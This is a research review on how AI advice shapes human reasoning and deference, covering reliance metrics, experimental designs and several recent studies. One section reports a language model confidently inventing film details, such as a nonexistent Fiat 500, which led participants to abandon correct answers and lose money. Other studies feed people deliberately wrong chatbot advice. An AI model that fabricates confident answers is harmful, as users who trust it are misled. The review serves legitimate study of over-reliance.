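# How AI decision support affects human reasoning and deference

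## What counts as reasoning or deference, and how each is measured

AI decision support is software that helps a person choose. For most of its history, it gave one output at a time, such as a defendant's risk of re-arrest, a label for a medical scan, or a yes or no on a loan. Assistants built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can also output reasoning for their answers, the assumptions under a plan, or the drawbacks of each option. This extra material might help people think, or it might just make an answer more persuasive. In much of the research on how people use AI, researchers try to determine which happens.

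Many experiments on reasoning and deference deliberately include wrong advice, because people who check advice and people who simply follow it can make the same choice when the advice is right. For example, a tenant asks an AI assistant whether to renew her lease or move to a flat farther from her office. The assistant recommends moving, because the rent is £120 a month lower and the train will cost only £90. She looks up the fare, sees that the figure assumes three office days a week, which is her schedule, and moves. Her neighbour gets the same advice to the same question, reads only the first line and also moves. If both commuted five days a week, the train would cost £150. The tenant would notice the false assumption and stay, while her neighbour would move and lose £30 a month.

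Deference means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the answer is right. A person who follows the AI's advice after judging it for themselves has not deferred. Experimenters can't observe deference directly, so they measure reliance, the behaviour of following advice, usually by recording whether people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Complementarity, the result people usually hope for, means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

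*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude that is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a person short of time may follow a system she distrusts. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for measuring behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, so self-report accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did.

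### When deferring makes sense

Over-reliance sounds like a failing, but a policy that produces a lot of it can be the best one available. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the case of a person who chooses between two options and has no ability at all to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. If *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of its advice that the person follows, her expected accuracy is

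*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the person using it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Following 70% of its advice gives her an expected accuracy of 58%, while following all of it gives 70%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, following more of its advice raises her expected accuracy, up to the AI's own. Someone who occasionally overrides the AI to feel involved therefore does worse on average than someone who accepts every answer without looking. Copying the AI is her best strategy, even though it means accepting all of its wrong answers.

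Philosophers have a version of this dispute. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts two accounts of how users should treat an AI system that deserves to count as an authority. On the pre-emption account, the AI's output replaces the user's own reasons, while on the total-evidence account it joins them as one weighty reason among others. The formula above supports pre-emption for someone whose own reasons carry no information about where the AI goes wrong, but not for the tenant, because she knows how often she goes to the office and the assistant doesn't. *Epistemic Deference to AI* favours the total-evidence account and argues that users should keep assessing the system's reliability instead of assuming it. That seems right for anyone with knowledge of her own to contribute, and a user who discards her own reasons also has little left with which to assess the system.

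### Twenty cases

The usual measures are simple ratios, which can differ widely even for the same set of decisions. Suppose a user makes 20 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 16 of them. She rejects 2 of the 16 right answers, accepts 3 of the 4 wrong ones, and corrects the other. She also writes down her own answer each time before seeing the AI's. The two answers differ in 8 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in 3 of the 5 where it is right and 2 of the 3 where it is wrong. She always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it.

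| Measure | Formula | This user | Someone who always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 15/20 = 75% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Agreement | final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 17/20 = 85% | 100% |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 5/8 = 62.5% | 100% |
| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ cases where the AI is wrong | 3/4 = 75% | 100% |
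| Under-reliance | right advice rejected ÷ cases where the AI is right | 2/16 = 12.5% | 0% |

Accuracy alone cannot show who reasoned. The copier scores higher despite having thought about nothing, and people who behave in opposite ways can have the same score. A second user who catches all 4 of the AI's errors but rejects 5 of its right answers also scores 75%, with over-reliance of zero and under-reliance of 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that when an AI is right 70% of the time, a user can reach a final accuracy of 70% while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice.

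If the first user had accepted 17 answers at random, her expected accuracy would have been 71%. Her actual accuracy of 75% is slight evidence that she used some reasoning to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The difference amounts to less than one case out of twenty, which is one reason experiments need many people and plenty of errors. Psychologists also use signal detection measures, which separate the ability to spot errors from a general tendency to accept answers.

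Researchers do not agree on the formulas either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. The definitions in its appendix divide both over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements, and count over-reliance only when a person gives up a correct first answer for a wrong one. Under these definitions, the same behaviour by the user above gives an over-reliance of 2/8, or 25%, instead of the table's 75%, and her under-reliance doubles to 25%. Readers therefore have to check what each study divided by before comparing over-reliance figures.

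Studies differ in how they count one kind of case. In one of the 20 decisions, the user and the AI made the same mistake independently, and she kept her answer. Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts this as over-reliance because she ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which leaves the case out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance from the second answer when the first already matches the advice. The remaining two studies assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The traditional view is sensible for counting harm, but the appropriateness view is better for studying reasoning because it includes only cases in which the person had something to decide about the advice.

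It yields two rates for cases where people first disagreed with the advice. One is the share of right advice they then adopt, here 3 out of 5. The other is the share of wrong advice they resist, here 1 out of 3. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine them into a ratio, the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following harmful advice. A value of 1 means that people follow both equally often. The user followed 2 of the 3 pieces of wrong advice, so her ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.67, or 0.9. When she first disagreed with the AI, she was therefore slightly more likely to adopt its wrong answers than its right ones. The little discernment she showed overall came from her first answers, not from how she handled the advice. Neither accuracy nor agreement shows this.

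For numerical answers, researchers measure deference by weight of advice: (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). Someone who guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, hears 800 from the AI and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it fully.

Of the 22 studies, 16 report accuracy, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. This matters because an interface that makes people more suspicious of all AI advice, right or wrong, will look successful if a study measures only over-reliance.

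### The rational agent as a yardstick

Scoring people against an answer key can also be unfair to them. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give the example of a person who sees a forecast of likely rain and takes an umbrella. That person has decided well, even if the day stays dry. Decisions should be compared with the best choice that the available information allowed, under a scoring rule that the person knew about. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions against this standard. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best choice. In the other 29, "participants over-relied" may be a fair description of what people did, but it is weak evidence that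 they reasoned badly, because a perfect reasoner given the same information might not have known better.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure of reliance on a hypothetical rational agent who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer. The agent knows how these are statistically related to the correct answer, and picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff.

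1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
2. The benchmark is the agent's expected score when it may choose case by case. Benchmark minus baseline is the most that teamwork could add.
3. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. It is the switch rate under another name.
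4. A second, handicapped agent has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose in which cases.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the handicapped agent, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between the handicapped agent and the real person, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the amount that teamwork could add, so that experiments with different payoffs can be compared.

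In the 20 cases, the user's first answers were right 14 times and the AI's 16 times, so the baseline is 80%. If the details of each case were enough to settle every disagreement, the agent gets 19 right, or 95%, and misses only the case in which the user and the AI were both wrong. It switches to the AI's answer in 5 of the 8 disagreements. The user also switched in 5, so her reliance loss is zero, and the whole 20-point gap between her 75% and the agent's 95% is discrimination loss. Advising her to trust the AI either more or less would not help, because she needs a way to tell which of its answers are wrong.

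Guo and colleagues note that many experiments have found people with AI doing worse than the AI alone, and they recalculated the results of three well-known ones. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent would have. Bansal and colleagues had thought this was the likely reason explanations did not help, but it accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the rational agent gained almost nothing from using their judgments, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity with any interface.

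*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a function of the model's inputs and its prediction. Under the benchmark, an agent who already has both and processes them perfectly therefore learns nothing from the explanation, as Guo and colleagues also observe. If an explanation improves the decisions of people who have the same information, it must do so by helping with something they find hard, such as noticing a relevant detail or weighing it properly. People who cannot see all of the model's inputs may also learn something new from it.

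The benchmark can only be used when the right answer and the payoff are known. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues treat every case in the data as fully predictable, which overstates how well the agent can do, although a coarser calculation led them to the same conclusions. Their agent also has to choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so the benchmark does not account for a third answer that improves on both. Finally, it measures only the choice and not how the person made it, so someone can match the benchmark out of habit.

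### How experimenters build the tests

Most of these measures need a first answer, so most experiments ask for one. In a typical trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, make a binary prediction about them and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and select the features that the AI highlighted, to check that they read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis let people decide before and after the advice. This design shows who changed their answer and in which direction, except when the first answer already agreed with the AI. Bo and colleagues discarded those cases, about 13% of the answers to their LSAT questions.

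Asking people to answer a question before they consult an AI changes how they use it, so studies that use this step for measurement shouldn't assume it is neutral. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave 130 people two brain teasers that tend to provoke a quick wrong answer, the Monty Hall problem and the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Participants without AI got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start, through three ready-made prompts, got 49%. Those invited to answer alone first got 38% on that attempt and 67% after they could consult ChatGPT. The higher score may not reflect better reasoning, because ChatGPT's replies were always correct and copying them scored as well as checking them. The people invited to answer first also used about twice as many prompts as those who had ChatGPT from the start, 1.33 each against 0.63, so many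 in the latter group may never have seen the right answer.

It is less clear in which direction asking for an unaided first answer distorts the results. Schoeffer and colleagues worry that people become anchored to their first guess, and note that many real decisions don't include this step. Bo and colleagues defend it because paid online participants with no stake in the task would otherwise copy the AI at artificially high rates. Both could be right. Figures from such experiments probably understate how much people copy when they open the assistant before thinking.

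Tasks that offer only "yes" and "no" also miss a clear form of deference, in which a person who would otherwise have admitted not knowing adopts the AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) let participants withhold judgment. In one comparison with no money at stake, they did so at a rate of 0.35 without AI advice and 0.01 with it. When participants were paid for accuracy, the rate with AI advice rose only to 0.07.

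Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of four versions of the same advice: a plain answer with a short explanation, the same text with a reminder to verify it, the same text with its uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that left the reader to work out the final answer. Because assignment was random, an average difference between the groups comes from the interface, though not necessarily from better thinking. An interface that adds reasons to a recommendation also adds length and an air of authority, and the average difference doesn't show which of these influenced people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) partly addresses this problem by revealing the prediction and its explanation at separate stages of one decision, so that researchers can measure the effect of each.

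Measured appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But when the cases are split by whether the AI was right, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations increased adherence about equally for good and bad advice. Participants had become slightly more compliant, which is enough to raise the score when an AI is right more often than wrong.

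Researchers can measure over-reliance, meaning how often people follow wrong advice, only if the AI is wrong often enough, so they deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, in its output. Bo and colleagues prepared one correct and one incorrect piece of advice for each LSAT question and showed the two kinds at equal rates. Participants got 36.0% of the questions right alone and 46.1% with the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if the final answer had been correct whenever either the participant or the AI was correct. The seeded errors also let the researchers see that their three modified versions of the advice mostly reduced reliance on correct advice as well as incorrect advice. *Thinking Twice* had no errors in its advice, so it could not measure over-reliance.

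Seeded errors make a study less realistic. If an assistant is wrong half the time rather than one time in twenty, participants may catch an error early and become wary in a way they never would outside the study. Lowering the error rate brings back the problem of the 20 cases, where the result depended on four decisions. Participants also need a way to detect the error. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the false claim from the true ones, they can catch it only by luck, and the objection of Hullman and colleagues applies in full.

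Another way to separate reasoning from copying is to give people information that the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) does this with job candidates. Each résumé has ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, where personality fit represents what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. In the first phase, participants do not see personality fit. In the second phase, which lasts 20 more rounds, they see it but the AI still does not. They also receive new training on ten past candidates, which shows them that the added rating matters. In every round they decide, read the AI's recommendation, and decide again. If accuracy rises less between the phases for people who read the model's reasoning, then the reasoning has caused them to make less use of what only they knew. In the hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic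 Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), only the participant knows the role that an applicant would fill, and only the algorithm knows the applicant's personality type.

This design is the closest to the case of the tenant and her office days. It is probably also the fairest test of whether a person contributes anything, because copying the AI can lead to worse decisions even when the AI is working properly. It is artificial in that the experimenters give people the missing fact as a number and teach them that it matters, whereas outside the laboratory much of the difficulty is realising that the assistant lacks some information.

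All of these methods assume an answer key, but people now ask language models questions that have none. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that a simple accept-or-reject measure suits such systems poorly, because their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and advice about a career or a relationship has no agreed standard of correctness. Researchers can instead rate written rationales. Participants explain their choice, and at least two raters score each text against a fixed list: whether the writer names the deciding fact, considers an alternative, and notices a false premise. The researchers first remove any sign of which interface the participant used, so that raters can't favour one, and then check how well the raters agree. However, an assistant that gives reasons also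 supplies material for a good rationale, which participants can quickly paraphrase, and people can compose reasons after they have chosen. Ratings are most informative when raters look for points that the AI's text did not contain. Raees and Papangelis list the measures in all 22 of their studies, and none is a rating of written rationales.

Testing people afterwards without the assistant avoids the paraphrasing problem. People work through a set of cases with the assistant, then face new cases of the same kind alone, and the researchers compare them with a group that practised without it. If the assisted group does better, its members learned something they can use on their own, but if it does worse, they may have relied on the assistant instead of practising the skill themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which writers who had used a language model went on producing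 less varied ideas after the researchers removed it. Raees and Papangelis say that few studies of reliance measure the loss of skill. A later test gives little evidence of how people made the original decisions, though, because someone can check every figure an assistant gives her and catch its mistakes, yet remember nothing useful a week later.

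## Answers without reasons

Testing whether an assistant's reasons or assumptions help people think requires a baseline of how people behave when it simply answers. Two sets of experiments from 2026 come close to providing one. In both, people could take answers from a language model that was often or nearly always wrong. One assistant added a short rationale to its answers and the other added a sentence or two of invented detail, but the researchers did not vary this material, and neither assistant set out its assumptions or its reasoning step by step.

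### Seven puzzles and a misleading chatbot

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the difficulty is in doubting the first answer long enough to check it.

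Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven reworded puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people in three experiments with preregistered hypotheses. For the main part of the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. A third worked alone. The others could use or ignore a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and with equal confidence.

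Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

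The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they used the chatbot, and some would have said "10 cents" without it. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, a wrong answer from the chatbot cut their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%. On that estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right one. That is still serious harm from a tool that people consulted to do better. Participants did show some ability to detect errors, since they rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones.

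People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65.3 for people without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not measurably less confident. Some of the roughly 12-point increase in confidence was justified, because the chatbot raised average accuracy by about 5 points across its right and wrong answers.

Answers without reasons can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested rating. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In those cases, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

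### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave let 485 people use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit didn't increase reliance on the AI, though Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People under time pressure opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% for those without a limit, and both groups followed wrong answers about equally often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without).

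The time limit made people less accurate, with or without help. On the puzzle they solved alone, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People who had a correct chatbot were therefore much more accurate under the time limit than people working alone without one.

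Time pressure also made it less useful to reject bad advice. When hurried participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time. They rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as an error.

Payment and feedback had a much larger effect on reliance. In the third experiment, about half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Most of the modified advice that Bo and colleagues tested did not improve both how often people rejected wrong answers and how often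 they followed right ones.

It is less clear that people became better at judging the chatbot. Payment and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle that people solved alone, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with working alone, having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the comparison group and about 19 in the paid group. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the baseline is noisy, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. The simplest explanation is that people tried harder at the puzzles, and those who solved a puzzle themselves could see that the chatbot was wrong.

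Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback may account for much of the combined effect, because someone who copies an answer and immediately sees that it was wrong learns something about the chatbot that she would not have learned from payment alone.

### Whether the results need a "System 3"

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. "Ten cents" is a System 1 answer, and checking the total takes System 2. Shaw and Nave argue that this scheme is outdated because it locates all thinking inside the head. They add System 3, which is automated, data-driven reasoning that takes place in an AI system and responds to the user.

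On their account, people can use System 3 in two main ways. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using her own intuition or deliberation. Cognitive surrender is thus a form of deference in which the person has barely thought about the answer.

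Shaw and Nave did not measure how much participants thought. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. By this rule, 73.2% of the cases across the three experiments were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. But a participant who worked through the sum, wrongly got 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering. One who ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the puzzle herself would count as offloading, even though she had delegated nothing to it. Shaw and Nave also predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but they asked participants only for answers and confidence ratings.

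Ordinary accounts of how people take advice explain much of the same behaviour. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, estimates that they give the AI more weight when they think it is accurate and less when they are confident in their own view. These tendencies would predict most of what Shaw and Nave found. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Those who received feedback, and so could learn that the chatbot made mistakes, rejected more of its errors.

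The older two-system theory also explains more than Shaw and Nave allow. Their chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, so a participant whose first thought was "10 cents" saw the chatbot give the same answer. System 2 is supposed to engage when something seems wrong, and here nothing did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI help, found a similar effect. Under-reliance on correct advice rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer. A better test of surrender would use a chatbot that gave wrong answers nobody would think of unaided.

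Shaw and Nave's main reply is that people kept deferring to the chatbot even after feedback. If people followed it only because they believed it was accurate, they argue, seeing its errors should have made them follow it less. It did, and the share of wrong answers they followed fell from 80% to 58%. Someone with long and mostly good experience of ChatGPT has no obvious reason to abandon it after a few bad answers, so the remaining 58% can be explained without a new kind of thinking.

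None of the three experiments tested this directly by comparing the same answers from an AI and from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes the nearest evidence, an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

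In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that AI differs from a human adviser because it is effortless to use, always available and never tired, and Shaw adds that it covers almost every subject. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw also says that AI shows few signs of doubt. These differences probably make people defer more often. But they make advice easier to get and more convincing, and existing theories already include both factors. "Cognitive surrender" is a useful name for something people do, but the results can be explained without a third system.

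### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The main outcome was whether people held back from answering, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank answer or random typing as suspended judgment.

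Researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions to get their model, Step 3.5 Flash, to make up answers. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked about her car, the model named a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a vintage Fiat 600 on different occasions.

In the first experiment, participants suspended judgment on 36% of the questions without AI and on 6% when they could ask the model. About a tenth of the requests to the model failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments added financial incentives. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate without AI, then with it.

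| Experiment | Payment | Suspended judgment | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rules stated once | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at each question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI answer always on screen | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total. Extra guesses alone could not have lowered that total, so some participants must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. Two of the 18 stored replies at least partly matched an answer that the researchers accepted, so someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% on average, about the same as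 if they had copied every reply.

Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Payment restored only a little caution. When participants saw a reminder of the payment rules at each question, payment raised the rate of suspended judgment among those with AI from 2% to 8%, closing less than a sixth of the gap with paid participants without AI, whose rate was 41%. Payment closed about a third of the gap in accuracy, partly because people consulted the AI less, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on caution, but none of the three experiments showed this reliably.

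The remaining deference cost participants money. With reminders on screen, the average results imply that paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions and those without AI lost about 3 cents, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing.

### How much of this deference was reasonable

The film experiments can't measure appropriate reliance, because almost all the advice they gave people was wrong. Someone who always rejected AI advice would have looked like an ideal user. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, that might be an improvement, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with mostly correct answers.

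Shaw and Nave's design is better in this respect because their chatbot was right about half the time, but that is still unusually inaccurate. Their figures imply that, if people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, having it available would raise average scores once it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. Nave says in the interview with The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it". In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw says that when surrender is adaptive is still an open question.

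Participants in the film experiments also had fair reasons to expect a good answer. They did not know which model they were using, or that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three were wrong about Monica's car but often right about the other films. The payment rules made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so people whose confidence averaged 73.5 were acting sensibly on what they believed. They were mistaken to believe the AI, but little on the screen could have warned them. One reply described the imaginary Fiat 500 as a notable part of Monica's practical character. *Epistemic Deference to AI* lists this lack of "failure markers" among its reasons against letting an AI's output replace one's own.

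But reasonable trust doesn't explain everything. In two of the three experiments with payment, paying participants raised accuracy only among people with AI, even though they saw the same bad advice as unpaid participants. The extra correct answers probably came from knowledge or hunches that participants already had and would otherwise have dropped in favour of the AI's answer. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere, but if payment had mainly encouraged people to search, those without AI should have improved too. Shaw and Nave's participants had even less reason to defer to the AI, since anyone could check a puzzle answer with simple arithmetic.

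People do not always defer this much. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* ignored the AI's good advice more often than they were misled by its bad advice. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from its help, and gave up a correct answer on its advice only 1.7% of the time. These rates are not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, which includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

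## Showing the model's reasoning

Users of the film chatbot saw little on the screen to warn them that it had made up an answer. Showing a model's reasoning could warn them, because people who see which facts it used may notice that it left out one they know. Researchers can test this by giving one group a recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with reasons.

### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

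Zenan Chen, Ruijiang Gao and Yingzhi Liang made this comparison with 752 people in the résumé experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. Participants judged candidates for 20 rounds without the rating for personality fit, then for 20 rounds with it. The AI never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second 20 rounds.

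The right decision depended on a formula that participants had to infer:

score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

A logistic model, which turns a score into a probability, generated the hiring outcomes. Each extra point of personality fit multiplied the odds of a hire by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. Suppose one candidate has 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for fit, while another has 2, 3 and 5. The AI sees only education and experience, which give the first candidate the higher weighted score, 8.8 to 5.6. Adding personality fit puts the second candidate ahead, 13.1 to 10.3.

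Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase, who could not see personality fit, and less accurate than people in the second, who could. Agreeing with the AI more often would therefore tend to help people in the first phase and hurt them in the second. Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning would change how often people agreed with it.

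Participants made decisions before and after seeing the AI's recommendation and earned 7.5 cents for each correct one. They never learned which decisions were correct. A third of them saw the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. Another third first read a paragraph giving one reason for the recommendation, usually a comparison with past candidates. The rest read three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the same recommendation.

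| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the fit rating | Agreement with the fit rating | Accuracy gained from the fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The fit rating made every group much more accurate, so people who saw the AI's reasoning still used what only they knew, though the reasoning made them use it slightly less. With the rating, people who saw no reasoning went against the AI in 22.7% of rounds, compared with 18% to 19% for those who saw reasoning. The loss in accuracy was small. Over 20 rounds, the rating added 0.4 fewer correct decisions per person for those who read brief reasoning than for those who read none, and 0.6 fewer for those who read extensive reasoning.

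Part of this difference arises because people who saw the AI's reasoning were already modestly more accurate before they had the fit rating. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning made them more accurate by leading them to agree slightly more with the AI, which was a better judge than they were. A group that starts out more accurate has less to gain later, even if the reasoning does it no harm.

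But the benefit probably can't explain the whole difference. If reasoning affected accuracy only by moving people toward the AI's answers, the 2.0-point rise in agreement among readers of extensive reasoning could have raised their first-phase accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Their gain from the rating was 3.2 points smaller, so at least 1.2 points of the difference would have to come from worse decisions in the second phase. For brief reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 0.7 points. The losses are small, and they occurred even though participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already made their own decision.

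The length of the model's reasoning made no measurable difference to agreement. One reason had about the same effect as three, so shortening the reasoning would not have removed the problem. This result differs from research on persuasion, which has generally found that longer arguments persuade more.

The experiment provides less evidence about showing a model's full reasoning trace, because no participant saw one. Gemini's original text was too long to read in each round, so the researchers used a second prompt to condense it. For the extensive version, that prompt asked for "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", written in the first person as if the writer were still working out the answer, so participants read only arguments for that decision.

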